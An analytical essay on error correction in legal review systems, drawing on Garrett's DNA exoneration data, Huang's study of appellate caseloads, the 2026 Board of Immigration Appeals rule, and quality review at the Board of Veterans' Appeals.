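*Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) follows the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA testing cleared after their convictions. Nearly all the convictions were for rape, murder or both, and the prisoners had served 12 years on average. Garrett found written decisions from the appeals or post-conviction reviews of 133 of the 200. He counted a conviction as reversed only if a court ordered a new trial before DNA evidence cleared the prisoner, and no higher court reinstated the conviction.

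Eighteen of the 133 won a reversal. Since all of these convictions were wrong, the correction rate was 14%. New juries convicted 12 of the 18 again at retrial. DNA tests cleared the other six before their retrials.

The 14% reversal rate is far above the 1–2% that Garrett gives for criminal review in general, partly because seven of the 18 reversals came from 12 death-penalty cases. Courts overturn most death sentences anyway, so the higher rate may not mean that judges could sense innocence. Without the death-penalty cases, the rate was 9% (11 of 121).

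Garrett then matched each of the 121 remaining prisoners with another prisoner whose case involved the same crimes and had a reported decision in the same state and year. He took the first case that fitted, before checking whether the prisoner had won.

| | Exonerees (121) | Matched prisoners (121) |
|---|---|---|
| Won a reversal | 11 (9%) | 12 (10%) |
| Won it by challenging the evidence at trial | 7 (6%) | 6 (5%) |
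| Sought state post-conviction review | 31% | 15% |
| Sought federal habeas corpus | 17% | 9% |

Nobody knows how many of the matched prisoners were guilty, because none had a DNA test. One of them was Daniel Holland, whom an Illinois jury convicted of rape after he confessed to police. He had suffered two broken ribs on the day of his interrogation. An appeal court ruled that the police had coerced him and reversed his conviction, but the state supreme court reinstated it. A federal judge later ruled for him, but a higher federal court overturned that ruling. A judge refused Holland's 1996 request for a DNA test, and Holland apparently died in prison.

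A better comparison group would have been prisoners whose guilt had been confirmed by DNA testing, but Garrett found only 36 with written decisions, and 15 of those were on death row.

If nearly all of the matched prisoners were guilty, the 10% is close to the rate at which courts overturn correct convictions. The courts would then have reversed correct and wrong convictions about equally often, as they would by choosing at random. There were so few reversals that chance could hide a real difference, and the figures are compatible with innocent prisoners winning about twice as often as the others, or less than half as often. One estimate that Garrett cites is that 3.3–5% of people sentenced to death for rape and murder in the 1980s were innocent. Even a ratio of two is small, because if 5% of convictions are wrong, courts would have to reverse wrong convictions 19 times as often as correct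 ones to break even.

However, reversing a conviction after an unfair trial is legally correct even if the defendant is guilty, and it usually leads to a retrial rather than immediate freedom.

### What the prisoners argued and how courts answered

Garrett also recorded which evidence had helped to convict the 133 exonerees with written decisions, and whether they challenged it in later proceedings.

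| Evidence at trial | Exonerees | Challenged it in any way | Won a new trial by doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness identification | 104 | 47 (45%) | 4 |
| Forensic evidence | 77 | 25 (32%) | 6 |
| Informant's testimony | 30 | 12 (40%) | 1 |
| Confession | 20 | 13 (65%) | 0 |

About a third of the exonerees (45) challenged none of this evidence. Some probably had no new facts or no effective lawyer, and others had no suitable legal argument. All 29 exonerees who argued that the police had steered an eyewitness towards them lost. Under the Supreme Court's test, a judge may still admit such an identification if it seems reliable, perhaps because the witness is certain, even though a hint from the police can make a mistaken witness certain.

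Claims of innocence also rarely succeeded. Thirty-three exonerees raised an argument related to innocence, and three of them won, all because the prosecution had concealed evidence. Twenty argued directly that new evidence showed they were innocent, and none succeeded. Most of them probably had no strong new evidence before the DNA tests. Sixty argued that the evidence at trial had been too weak to convict them, and one won.

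In half of the 133 exonerees' cases, a court referred to the prisoner's guilt. In 32%, a court called an error harmless, and in 16% it did so after accepting that the prisoner's complaint had merit. Judges described the evidence of guilt as "overwhelming" in 10% of the exonerees' cases and 8% of the matched prisoners' cases, so this description did not indicate that a verdict was right.

The judges often relied on the same false evidence that had misled the jury. Earl Washington, who had an intellectual disability, confessed to a murder in Virginia and was sentenced to death. A federal appeal court emphasised that he had supplied details of the crime without prompting. Since he was innocent, he must have learned those details from someone else, and the jury in a later civil case found that a police investigator had fabricated the confession. Another court reading the same record would probably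 have made the same error.

In Larry Holdren's case, the prosecution's expert had linked hairs from the crime to him. A DNA test contradicted the expert, but a federal appeal court called the discrepancy harmless. Courts refused relief to at least 12 exonerees even after at least preliminary DNA results had excluded them. Forty-one of the 200 exonerees eventually received a pardon, often because no court could or would help.

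### Do wronged parties appeal more?

Shavell (1995) argues that appeals can be a cheaper way to reduce wrong decisions than spending more on every trial, because the losing party often knows whether the court made a mistake. If people with good grounds appeal and others don't, the higher court needs to review only a few cases, many of which will have been wrongly decided.

Suppose a reversal is worth $100 to the losing party and an appeal costs $10. The appeal court reverses half of the wrong decisions and 3% of the right ones. Before its cost, an appeal is worth an average of $50 to someone who lost because of a mistake, but only $3 to someone who deserved to lose. Only the first will appeal, so every decision that reaches the appeal court is wrong.

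If only people who deserved to win appealed, judges could reverse every appealed decision, but then people who deserved to lose would start appealing too. Schwartz, in *A Comment on The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, criticised Shavell for assuming that judges look only at what happened at the trial and infer nothing from the appeal itself. Shavell (1996), in *Reply to a Comment on The Appeals Process*, defended the assumption.

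In serious criminal cases, the decision to appeal reveals little about whether the verdict was wrong. The innocent prisoners knew they had been wrongly convicted, as Shavell's argument requires. But anyone facing decades in prison, guilty or not, has good reason to try for even a 10% chance of a new trial. If the guilty are as likely to succeed as the innocent, as Garrett's figures suggest, the prospect of losing discourages them no more than it discourages the innocent.

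The later rounds are a better test because fewer prisoners pursue them. Innocent prisoners pursued them about twice as often as the matched group, which fits Shavell's theory. However, persistent prisoners were probably also more likely to obtain a DNA test, and without one they wouldn't be in the study.

Innocent prisoners also attacked the main evidence against them about as often as the matched prisoners did, so knowing they were innocent seems to have had little effect on what they argued. An innocent person knows that an eyewitness is wrong, but may not know why or have the money to look for evidence that a court will accept. Shavell's argument works better when the loser can point to a mistake that the appeal judges can verify, such as a misreading of a contract.

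### The case for the courts

One defence of the appeal judges is that their job is not to retry the facts, because unlike the jury they didn't see the witnesses. Garrett largely accepts this, and calls some of the misjudgements "entirely understandable" given the strict legal tests and the lack of evidence before DNA testing. This is a good reason not to blame the judges, but it also means that a conviction can survive several courts without anyone reconsidering whether the witness was right.

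The courts did sometimes respond to doubts about guilt. Eleven of the 18 reversals concerned unreliable evidence at trial, and four more concerned evidence implicating someone else, which the prosecution had concealed or the trial judge had kept from the jury. But about half of the reversals in the matched group also concerned the evidence. Unless many of those prisoners were innocent too, judges who overturned convictions on factual grounds were not much better at picking out the innocent.

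A stronger objection is that Garrett's sample leaves out the courts' successes. An innocent person who wins an appeal and goes free never needs a DNA test. Suppose only a quarter of innocent people who win a reversal remain in the system long enough for DNA to clear them, perhaps because a second jury convicts them. If the courts reversed 29% of all wrongful convictions, the reversal rate among Garrett's exonerees would still be only about 9%. The matched group doesn't have this gap, because it includes people whether or not they later went free. The true correction rate could therefore be about three times the wrongful-overturn rate.

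A ratio of three is still far below 19, but keeping an innocent person in prison does much more harm than retrying a guilty one. If 5% of convictions are wrong, a ratio of three is good enough when the first harm is at least six or seven times the second. With Garrett's unadjusted rates, the first harm would have to be about 21 times the second. Many people would accept either figure, but at the unadjusted rates, choosing convictions for retrial by lottery would work just as well.

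Appeals also settle questions of law, so a ruling can be useful to other people even if it is wrong about the prisoner. The Supreme Court declined to hear 30 petitions from people whom DNA later cleared and accepted one, from Larry Youngblood. He argued that police had denied him a fair trial by storing biological evidence badly. In 1988 the Court ruled against him, holding that a defendant must show that the police acted in bad faith. The decision gave other courts a rule to follow, but in 2000 better tests on the same evidence proved Youngblood innocent.

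Other rulings may prevent wrongful convictions. When the New Jersey Supreme Court reversed McKinley Cromedy's conviction in 1999, it required trial judges to warn juries about the risk of mistakes when a witness identifies someone of another race. Garrett's later data on 250 exonerations include 74 black or Hispanic people, Cromedy among them, whom white eyewitnesses had misidentified. If such warnings make juries more careful, reversal rates will not show the benefit. They also will not show the mistakes that trial judges avoid because they fear an appeal, an effect Shavell described in 2006.

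### Bodies that can investigate afresh

If the trial record is misleading, a reviewer needs evidence from outside it. Six American states had set up innocence commissions by the time of Garrett's study, though he called the approach largely untested. England, Wales and Northern Ireland have had a Criminal Cases Review Commission since 1997. It can obtain documents from public bodies, interview witnesses and order forensic tests. It cannot overturn a conviction, but it can refer one to an appeal court if it sees a real possibility that the court will not uphold it.

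The commission refers about 3% of the applications it receives, and about seven in ten of those referrals succeed. This success rate has the same weakness as the Supreme Court's reversal rate, because it covers only the cases the commission selected. It shows that the commission is fairly good at predicting what appeal judges will do, but it doesn't measure how many innocent people the commission turns away.

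Andrew Malkinson spent 17 years in prison for a rape in Greater Manchester that he did not commit. A jury convicted him in 2004, mainly because eyewitnesses had identified him. By 2007 scientists had found another man's DNA on the victim's clothing. Malkinson applied to the Criminal Cases Review Commission in 2009, but it ordered no further DNA tests and rejected his application in 2012. It rejected a second application in 2020, the year he left prison.

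The charity APPEAL then arranged new DNA tests. The commission followed with its own tests, which pointed to another man on the police database, and referred the case to the Court of Appeal in January 2023. The court quashed the conviction that July. In 2024 the barrister Chris Henley concluded in an independent review that the commission could have helped clear Malkinson almost ten years earlier.

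For years the commission didn't use its power to get evidence that an appeal court working from the trial record would have lacked. Its legal standard may make this kind of mistake more likely. Because the commission has to predict what appeal judges will do, it may give up on a case that looks weak on the existing record, even though a new test could change that record completely.

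## Appeal courts under heavy caseloads and rules of deference

American courts have rules, called standards of review, about how sure an appeal judge must be before overturning a decision. These rules are meant to make appeals consistent, but a court with a heavy caseload may defer more than the rules require.

### Standards of review

The standard of review depends on what is in dispute. Federal appeal judges decide questions of law, such as what a statute means, afresh (*de novo*), without deferring to the trial judge. They overturn a trial judge's finding of fact only for clear error, which means they must be firmly convinced that it was a mistake. The "substantial evidence" standard, which applies to many government agencies' findings of fact, is even more deferential. It requires judges to accept a finding that a reasonable person could have reached on the evidence, even if they would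 have decided the other way.

A more deferential standard lowers both the correction rate and the wrongful-overturn rate, but not in the same proportion. Suppose judges score each decision by how wrong it looks, and the scores of right and wrong decisions form two bell curves whose centres are two standard deviations apart. Judges who consider cases afresh overturn a decision if its score is closer to the centre for wrong decisions than to the centre for right ones. Under the clear-error standard, they overturn it only if its score reaches the centre for wrong decisions, and under the substantial-evidence standard, only if its score is at least one standard deviation above that centre.

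| Standard | Correction rate | Wrongful-overturn rate | Change in accuracy if 10% of decisions are wrong | Change if 30% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh consideration | 84% | 16% | −5.9 points | +14.1 points |
| Clear error | 50% | 2.3% | +3.0 points | +13.4 points |
| Substantial evidence | 16% | 0.1% | +1.5 points | +4.7 points |

If one decision in ten is wrong, fresh consideration increases the number of wrong decisions, because the judges ignore how often the first decision is right. If three in ten are wrong, fresh consideration does slightly better than the clear-error standard. Under the substantial-evidence standard, judges introduce almost no new mistakes but leave 84% of the old ones uncorrected.

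These figures assume that judges read each case with the same care under every standard. With less time, they would find it harder to tell right decisions from wrong ones, and the two curves would move closer together.

### A flood of immigration appeals

Two federal judges, Richard Posner and John Gibbons, suspected that heavy caseloads were making appeal courts more deferential. Reversal rates had fallen for decades while caseloads grew, but that was weak evidence, because the mix of appeals had probably changed too.

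Bert Huang, a law professor (not the Huang who simulated conference committees), found a better test in *Lightened Scrutiny* (2011). In February 2002 the US Attorney General promised to clear a backlog of about 56,000 cases at the Board of Immigration Appeals, the Justice Department body that reviews immigration judges' decisions. The Board began letting single members uphold most deportation orders without giving reasons. It soon doubled its output, and a much larger share of the people who lost took their cases to the federal appeal courts.

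About three-quarters of these cases came from places covered by two of those courts, the Second Circuit (New York, Connecticut and Vermont) and the Ninth Circuit (the western states). Their caseloads rose by more than 40%, while those of the other circuits rose much less.

Huang studied civil appeals unrelated to immigration, such as contract, injury and copyright disputes. Immigration appeals bypass the federal trial courts, so the surge in them could not have affected the civil cases by crowding those courts. Huang counted a case as reversed if the appeal court undid any part of the trial court's ruling or sent the case back.

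Before the flood of cases, the Second Circuit reversed about 10% of civil appeals and the Ninth about 13%. Three years into it, both rates were about 4 percentage points lower than Huang's model predicted they would have been without it. This amounted to a loss of roughly four in ten reversals in the Second Circuit and three in ten in the Ninth. Rates stayed fairly steady in the study's nine other regional circuits, which served as the comparison group.

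Huang considered several other explanations for the drop. The number of civil appeals fell as gradually in the flooded circuits as elsewhere, which is evidence against a change in the civil cases. The drop also persisted when he excluded cases involving people without lawyers, which the courts handle differently, and then cases involving the federal government, whose lawyers may have been busy with immigration work.

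| Civil appeals included | Change in reversal rate, Second Circuit | Change in reversal rate, Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| All | −3.8 points | −3.9 to −4.2 points |
| Everyone had a lawyer | −4.8 to −5.1 points | −4.5 to −4.7 points |
| Everyone had a lawyer and the federal government was not a party | −6.0 to −6.7 points | −3.6 to −4.0 points |

(The ranges come from two assumptions about how quickly the flood began to affect the courts.)

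New judges with different politics do not seem to explain the drop in reversals. The Third Circuit, which borders the Second and is about the same size, gained judges appointed by President George W. Bush at roughly the same rate, and its reversals held steady. The September 11 attacks also seem an unlikely cause, because the shock should have caused a sudden change followed by a recovery, but the drop grew as the immigration cases kept coming.

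An earlier shortage of judges in the Second Circuit supports Huang's explanation. Judges left between 1996 and early 1998 and the Senate did not confirm replacements, leaving five of the court's 13 seats empty. Reversals fell sharply, then rebounded when the Senate filled four of the seats later in 1998. Politics can't easily explain both changes, because the departures and the new appointments each increased the share of judges appointed by Democrats.

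The evidence is good for a study of only two courts flooded with cases. Huang's standard errors are about one percentage point for all civil appeals, but conventional standard errors can be too small when so few courts are affected. Another event in both circuits at the same time could also have contributed to the result.

Howell (2026), in *Does Judicial Capacity Affect Appellate Outcomes?*, repeated Huang's analysis with the same official court records and got the same results. This confirms Huang's calculations but doesn't test the findings on new cases. Howell also used CourtListener, a public database that has nearly all the opinions that set precedents but far fewer of the others. The Second Circuit's reversals in that data stayed flat through both the vacancy crisis and the flood of cases.

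Howell concludes that the database is too noisy to show the effect. Another explanation is that the courts may have cut back on reversals mostly in routine cases, which they often decide without a published opinion. CourtListener lacks many of those cases, so it would not show the drop.

Howell's main study tests the reverse, whether adding judges raises the reversal rate, using about 713,000 opinions from 24 state appeal courts between 1970 and 2024. The text reports that each added judgeship was associated with a rise of 0.5 percentage points, but the results table gives 0.3. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from zero. Only four courts gained four or more judges at once, and the software's reading of the opinions differed from Howell's own about 14% of the time. The study therefore neither confirms nor contradicts Huang.

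### What fewer reversals mean

When appeal courts reverse fewer decisions, they do not necessarily leave more errors uncorrected, since some of the reversals they would otherwise have made might have been mistakes. Huang's records don't show which trial judges were right, so they can't be used to check this.

Huang suggests that busy courts may be right to defer more. Judge Calvert Magruder wrote that appeal judges' main advantage over trial judges is more time for "reflection and study". If they lose that time, they should be less confident in overruling a trial judge who saw the witnesses. Forcing them to reverse as often as before might add errors.

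Other judges describe less selective ways of saving time. Ruggero Aldisert warned that a court may affirm a decision because reversing it would require a long, researched opinion. Patricia Wald said that too many appeals failed because the lawyer had not raised a point in the right way earlier, and attributed this partly to time pressure. A court that takes these shortcuts would probably leave many serious mistakes uncorrected, since neither depends much on whether the trial judge was right.

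Huang leaves open which of these happened. The courts may also have relied more on staff lawyers, or they may have put off their hardest cases, which would mean that some of the missing reversals were only delayed.

The change was unfair to some litigants, whatever its effect on accuracy. A given civil appeal was less likely to succeed in New York after 2002 than before, because of unrelated immigration cases. Huang calls such differences between circuits "silent splits" because the courts still cite the same standards. The US Supreme Court has difficulty noticing them because it mainly looks for circuits that openly disagree about the law.

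### Do legal rules of deference change outcomes?

If caseloads can change how much judges defer, the official standard of deference may matter less than it seems. The best-known American standard came from the Supreme Court's 1984 decision in *Chevron*. If a statute was ambiguous, courts had to accept the responsible agency's interpretation if it was permissible. The Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in 2024, and critics feared that agencies would lose many more cases.

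In *Deference Realities* (2026), the law professor Edward Stiglitz (not the economist Joseph Stiglitz) tested whether such rules had mattered in the past. He used language models, trained on cases labelled by legal experts, to analyse about 500,000 published decisions of the Supreme Court and the federal appeal courts since 1875. He compared how often agencies won in three periods: before 1937, when courts mostly decided questions of law themselves; from 1937 to 1984, when they sometimes deferred; and under *Chevron*.

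Agencies did not consistently win more often in the Supreme Court or the appeal courts when the rules became more deferential. This was especially clear for the 1984 change.

This doesn't prove that the rules have no effect, for two reasons. First, an agency that expects deference may adopt bolder interpretations, which are harder to defend, so its success rate could stay the same even if judges had become more lenient. Second, the judges changed between periods, particularly on the Supreme Court after 1937. Stiglitz adjusts for some of these changes and estimates best and worst cases for what he can't measure, but acknowledges that some doubts may never be resolved.

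His explanation is that courts don't have time to study most agency decisions afresh, so they tend to defer whichever rule applies. When judges care about a case, they can usually find a way around the rule. Under *Chevron*, for example, a judge could avoid deferring by finding that the statute was not ambiguous. This explanation fits Huang's evidence that lack of time constrains judges, but it remains a hypothesis. *Chevron* also concerned agencies' interpretations of the law, so the study provides little evidence about deference to their findings of fact.

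Experience can make judges less deferential. In *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases*, Stobb and Kennedy (2023) examined more than 4,000 asylum cases that federal appeal courts decided between 2002 and 2017. For each judge, they counted how many asylum cases from the Board of Immigration Appeals the judge had already heard.

Judges who had heard more asylum cases were more willing to challenge the Board, but they did so in line with their own policy preferences. The effect was particularly strong on issues where the law requires judges to defer to the agency's expertise.

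Stobb and Kennedy cite research on patent appeals that found judges with technical training were more likely to overturn the patent office, while those with more years on the bench were not. Experience may still make a reviewer more accurate, since an experienced judge may know which parts of an asylum file matter and depend less on the agency's summary.

However, if experience mainly helped judges recognise mistakes, liberal and conservative judges should agree more as they gained it. Stobb and Kennedy expected them to agree less, with experienced liberal judges sending more cases back and others becoming more willing to uphold the Board. If judges move apart in this way, whether an applicant wins depends more on who hears the appeal. Deference would limit this noise, but it would also prevent some judges from correcting mistakes. Without a reference standard for asylum claims, nobody knows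 which effect is larger.

### Asylum appeals and the Board's new rule

In March 2026, the Supreme Court held in *Urias-Orellana v. Bondi* that federal appeal courts must apply the deferential substantial-evidence standard when they review whether an asylum applicant's mistreatment amounted to persecution, a central question in asylum cases. An immigration judge may believe everything an applicant says about threats and beatings, yet decide that they were not severe enough to count as persecution. The judge's decision mixes fact and law, so it had been unclear whether appeal courts should consider it afresh.

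In principle, the decision lowers both the correction rate and the wrongful-overturn rate. It also limits how far experienced judges who comply with it can follow their own policy preferences. Stiglitz's results are a reason not to expect a large change in how often applicants win, although he studied a different kind of deference.

The ruling makes the Board's own review more important. The Board is the Justice Department's internal check on its immigration judges. It defers to their findings of fact unless they are clearly wrong, but decides for itself whether those facts amount to persecution. Usually one member decides an appeal, and harder cases go to three.

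On 6 February 2026 the department published an interim rule, *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals* (Executive Office for Immigration Review, 2026), that would have ended this review in most cases. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia detailed the changes in *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026). The Board would have had to dismiss nearly every appeal within 15 days unless a majority of its permanent members voted, within 10 days of filing, to hear it. After a dismissal, the immigration judge's decision would have stood as the Board's own.

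Most people would also have had 10 days to appeal instead of 30. The main exception was for asylum applications that an immigration judge had rejected on their merits. Anyone who left an issue out of the notice of appeal would have lost the right to raise it later.

On 8 March, the day before the rule was due to take effect, the court struck down much of it because the department had not invited public comment first. The blocked parts included the automatic dismissals, the 10-day deadline and the loss of any issue not raised, according to NIPNLG's *BIA Interim Final Rule Explainer* (2026). Some lesser changes went ahead, such as requiring both sides to file their written arguments at the same time.

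On 17 November the department published a final rule, which its official abstract describes as the interim rule "with minor changes" (reproduced in NoticeWatch, *Appellate Procedures for the Board of Immigration Appeals*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the rule was due to take effect on 17 December. It restores the 10-day deadline for most appeals (The Rio Times, *US Cuts Immigrant Appeal Window to 10 Days*, 2026). On 23 November the Board ended its exception for late appeals in extraordinary circumstances, according to Navarro's *U.S. Revokes Key Protection for Immigration Appeals, Shortens Deadline to 10 Days* (2026).

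The department has now considered public comments, which weakens the objection that defeated the interim rule. But the court ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the changes themselves were lawful, so opponents could raise their other arguments again.

The department's main reason for the rule is the backlog, which grew from 37,285 appeals in 2015 to 202,946 in 2025. It argues that the Board should focus on new or complex legal questions, because members could already uphold many routine decisions without giving reasons. It also argues that people no longer need 30 days to appeal, since they can file online at any hour.

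The five non-profits that brought the case argued that the rule denied people meaningful review and the effective help of a lawyer. Only 33% of people in deportation proceedings had a lawyer in 2024, and 10 days is a short time to find one. Former immigration judges and Board members told the court that the notice of appeal used to be only a preliminary document, but under the rule would often be a person's only chance to raise an issue. EconoTimes' *US Cuts Deportation Appeal Deadline to 10 Days, Raising Fairness Concerns* (2026) reports that a commentary from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, also says the rule denies people a fair hearing.

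The backlog is a problem, and a review is worth less when it arrives years late. But automatic dismissal leaves almost all of the original decisions in place without checking them. If the Board hears one appeal in 20, chosen without regard to whether the decision was wrong, its correction rate and its wrongful-overturn rate both fall by 95%. It could do better by choosing the cases most likely to contain mistakes, but the department wants it to choose those with novel legal questions. Misreading the evidence in an ordinary case is a serious mistake for an immigration judge to make, but it doesn't raise a novel legal question.

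Together with *Urias-Orellana*, the rule could mean that nobody independently reconsiders whether an asylum applicant's experiences amount to persecution. The Board would dismiss the appeal without studying it, and the federal court would then have to defer to the immigration judge's answer.

The rule could also cause another surge of cases in the federal courts, because people can appeal an automatic dismissal there immediately. If those courts again respond by reversing less often in other cases, some of the harm will fall on people with no connection to immigration. The officials who sped up the Board's work in 2002 don't seem to have foreseen the first surge, according to a study that Huang cites.

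## Quality review at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals, part of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), hears appeals from veterans when the department refuses them disability payments or other benefits. In 1998 it began having staff attorneys check a sample of its judges' draft decisions for mistakes. The Board chose the sample at random, so researchers could later compare the reviewed decisions with similar ones that weren't reviewed.

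### From claim to court

A claim goes first to a regional office, whose staff decide whether each injury or illness is connected to military service and how disabling it is. Veterans who disagree can appeal to the Board. A staff attorney there drafts a decision for a judge to review and sign. The judge can grant the benefit, deny it, or send the case back to the regional office for more work.

Veterans who lose at the Board can appeal to the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims, which is independent of the department and takes no new evidence. The court can uphold or reverse the Board's decision, but most often it sends the case back for the Board to decide again (a remand). The law requires the Board to explain its decisions well enough for the court to review them, so the court can remand a case because of a poor explanation, without finding that the veteran deserved the benefit.

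The quality reviewers check judges' draft decisions before the Board issues them and before any appeal reaches the court. If they find a legal error, they send the judge a memorandum so that the judge can correct the draft. The judge doesn't have to follow their advice.

### A test by random selection

*Quality review of mass adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) examined nearly 600,000 of the Board's cases, most of them decided between 2003 and 2016. During that time the Board selected 5–10% of drafts for review. One of the researchers, David Ames, had been chief of the Board's quality review office.

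The Board selected drafts for review at random. Pathologists and litigants, by contrast, choose which cases get a second look, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the review from the kind of case. Because the Board handled so many cases, the reviewed and unreviewed drafts should have contained almost the same mix of judges, illnesses and mistakes. If the reviews worked, veterans should have appealed a smaller share of the reviewed decisions than of the unreviewed ones, and the court should have sent a smaller share back.

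Ho and colleagues report that quality review had "no appreciable effect" on appeals or reversals, and they describe their estimates as precise. Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans' Claims System* (2019) reports that the reviewed and unreviewed decisions had indistinguishable rates of appeal and remand.

By a rough calculation, the study could probably have detected a fall in the appeal rate from 10% to 9.5%. This assumes that the reviewers read 5% of 600,000 drafts and that veterans appealed about 10% of decisions, as they did around 2000. The standard error of the difference in appeal rates would then be about 0.2 percentage points.

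The reviewers found errors in fewer than one draft in ten, so the programme had little room to reduce appeals. If they flagged 7% of drafts, and veterans would ordinarily have appealed 10% of those, then preventing every one of these appeals would have lowered the overall rate by 0.7 percentage points. Preventing half of them would have lowered it by 0.35 points, which the study could have missed. The result is strong evidence that the programme as a whole did very little to reduce appeals, but weaker evidence that the memoranda had no effect on the few decisions they concerned.

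### What the reviewers missed

The reviewers hadn't flagged most of the mistakes that led the court to send cases back. SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an op-ed by two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, reports that the reviewers found defective reasoning one-sixth as often as the court did in the same decisions. It also reports that when the reviewers judged a decision free of error and the veteran appealed, the court reversed it or sent it back about three-quarters of the time.

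Judged against the court's view, the reviewers caught at most about one in six of the reasoning defects in these decisions. Veterans did not appeal noticeably fewer of the reviewed decisions than of the others, so this comparison probably doesn't miss many cases in which the reviewers repaired a decision and the veteran therefore didn't appeal.

The reviewers missed so much partly because of what they counted as an error. In the programme's early years, they checked whether the draft dealt with every issue, accounted for all the evidence, cited the right law, explained its reasoning, followed proper procedure and met basic standards of format, such as correct spelling. A draft failed if it had one error in any of these six areas.

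The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that the Board was understating its accuracy by counting format errors. GAO's *Veterans' Benefits* (2002) points out that these made up 38% of the recorded errors in 2001 and that most would never cause the court to send a case back. At GAO's request, the Board recalculated its accuracy without them, and the figure rose from 87% to 92%. Yet in 1999 and 2000 the court had reversed or sent back, at least in part, about 67% of the Board decisions it ruled on.

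Later rules made it difficult to record an error. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda 2023), testimony to Congress on behalf of GAO, describes the procedure at that time. The reviewers looked only for errors that the Board called "undebatable". Most of the reviewing attorneys and their chief had to agree that the draft contained such an error before they could send a judge a memorandum. A judge who disagreed could ask the Board's chief counsel to withdraw the finding.

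Whether an explanation is adequate is nearly always debatable. Inadequate explanations account for about three-quarters of the court's reasons for sending cases back, so a rule of this kind excludes most of what the court objects to. Curda's description came after the period Ho and colleagues studied, but they found that the Board counted errors very deferentially then too.

The Board's rule is even more deferential than the federal appeal courts' clear-error standard, because several people have to be sure of the mistake and the judge can still leave it in. The rule probably keeps the rate of wrongly overturned decisions close to zero, but the correction rate is also close to zero. The reviews therefore seem to have failed because the reviewers changed very little, rather than because they replaced good decisions with bad ones.

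### Why an accuracy target discourages finding errors

The reviewers were supposed to correct errors in drafts, but the Board also used their findings to calculate its accuracy rate, the share of sampled drafts in which they found no error. Recording errors therefore made the Board look less accurate.

The Board had a strong interest in reporting a high rate. It reported the rate to Congress and the public, and according to Stanford News, such performance measures affect the agency's funding. For more than a decade, the reported rate stayed between 91% and 95%. It was 94% in 2018, although the Board had raised its output by 62% in one year, from 52,661 decisions to 85,288. Judges had to decide 25 to 30 cases a week, many with thousands of pages of evidence, and one told the researchers, "I could have integrity here or I could stay employed."

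The Board can meet the 92% goal it adopted in 2022 only if reviewers find errors in no more than 8 of every 100 drafts. If more drafts than that contain errors, reviewers would have to overlook some of them for the Board to meet its goal.

| Drafts that contain an error | Largest share of them that reviewers can flag if the Board is to report 92% accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8% | 100% |
| 16% | 50% |
| 30% | 27% |
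| 50% | 16% |

Nobody knows the true error rate. If it is well above 8%, better reviewing would find more errors and the Board would miss its target. The easiest way to meet the target would then be to define errors more narrowly.

Ho and colleagues conclude from internal records that the programme's failure was "likely by design". A longer companion article, *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* by Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues, argues that the Board used the programme to placate Congress with an appearance of accuracy. The department's general counsel had questioned the reported rates in 2010 because the court was sending so many cases back.

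The evidence that the reviews had no effect is stronger than the evidence about motives. Respect for judges' independence can also lead to a narrow definition of error, and Board officials told GAO that this was why the reviewers looked only for undebatable errors. Either motive would produce a high accuracy rate and few corrections.

Ames had inside knowledge of the programme and said he had come to suspect that his office's work "was not benefiting veterans". His account is valuable but not neutral, because he had also designed a pilot of an alternative. His views could have influenced how the researchers interpreted the internal records, but could hardly have changed which drafts the Board selected or how the court ruled on them.

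### The Board's defence

Kenneth Arnold, the Board's vice chairman, defended its figures at a hearing in November 2023 (House Committee on Veterans' Affairs, *Examining the VA Appeals Process*, 2024). He said the reviewers and the court see different cases. The reviewers' sample includes decisions in the veteran's favour, while the court sees only cases in which the Board refused something and the veteran chose to appeal.

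This is a good reason not to compare the two rates directly. Veterans appeal about 8% of the Board's decisions, and the court sends back about 80% of those, or roughly 6 of every 100 decisions. An accuracy rate of 92% is compatible with that, but it would be even if the reviewers were flagging entirely different decisions from the court. The selection of decisions for appeal also can't explain why the reviewers found defective reasoning so much less often than the court did in the same decisions.

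Arnold also argued that a remand is often weak evidence of a decision's quality. In 78% of the appeals filed, he said, the case goes back without a judge of the court seeing it. The lawyers for the veteran and the department agree on a remand, the court's clerk approves it, and the veteran's lawyer can claim a fee. These fees total $45–50 million a year. When the judges do rule, he said, they uphold about 500 decisions a year and reverse only one or two dozen.

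Zachary Stolz, a partner in a law firm that represents veterans, replied that these numbers leave out the cases that judges send back. In 2022 judges upheld 411 decisions and set aside about 1,120 at least in part, so they upheld about 27%. Stolz has an interest in the matter, but he is right about the count. He also noted that the department's own lawyers must consent to a remand by agreement. GAO likewise reports that such agreements generally acknowledge a factual or legal error, or a need for more information.

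It is less clear how many of these errors cost veterans money. Arnold described a veteran who had already won the highest rate of payment at the Board. Private lawyers appealed twice, and each time the court sent the case back for a better explanation, but the payment never changed. One member of Congress cited testimony that something changes after 69% of remands. Arnold objected that some of those changes came three years later, when the evidence was different.

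The court's decisions are therefore a reasonable reference standard for whether the Board followed the law, but a poor one for whether veterans got the right benefits. Whether the Board followed the law matters more for judging the programme, because one of the programme's stated goals was to reduce the number of cases the court sent back, although by 2023 Board officials were telling GAO that this was not their goal.

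### What the comparison could not measure

Reviewing one draft in twenty can't directly correct many decisions, even if the reviewers are excellent. In 2022 the reviewers read 1,779 draft decisions under the Board's newer appeals procedure and found errors in 144. At the same rate, about 1,760 of the roughly 21,750 drafts they didn't read would have contained errors. If the programme helped most veterans, it must have done so by making judges more careful or better informed in all their cases.

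The study couldn't detect that kind of benefit. If judges took more care because the reviewers might pick any draft, reviewed and unreviewed decisions would have improved equally, and the two groups would still look the same. The same is true if a judge learned from a memorandum and avoided the mistake in later cases.

The court's rulings show no sign of a general improvement in the Board's decisions. The court sent back more than 80% of appealed decisions, at least in part, between 2019 and 2022, compared with 67% sent back or reversed around 2000. But the two figures count cases differently, and the mix of appeals may have changed.

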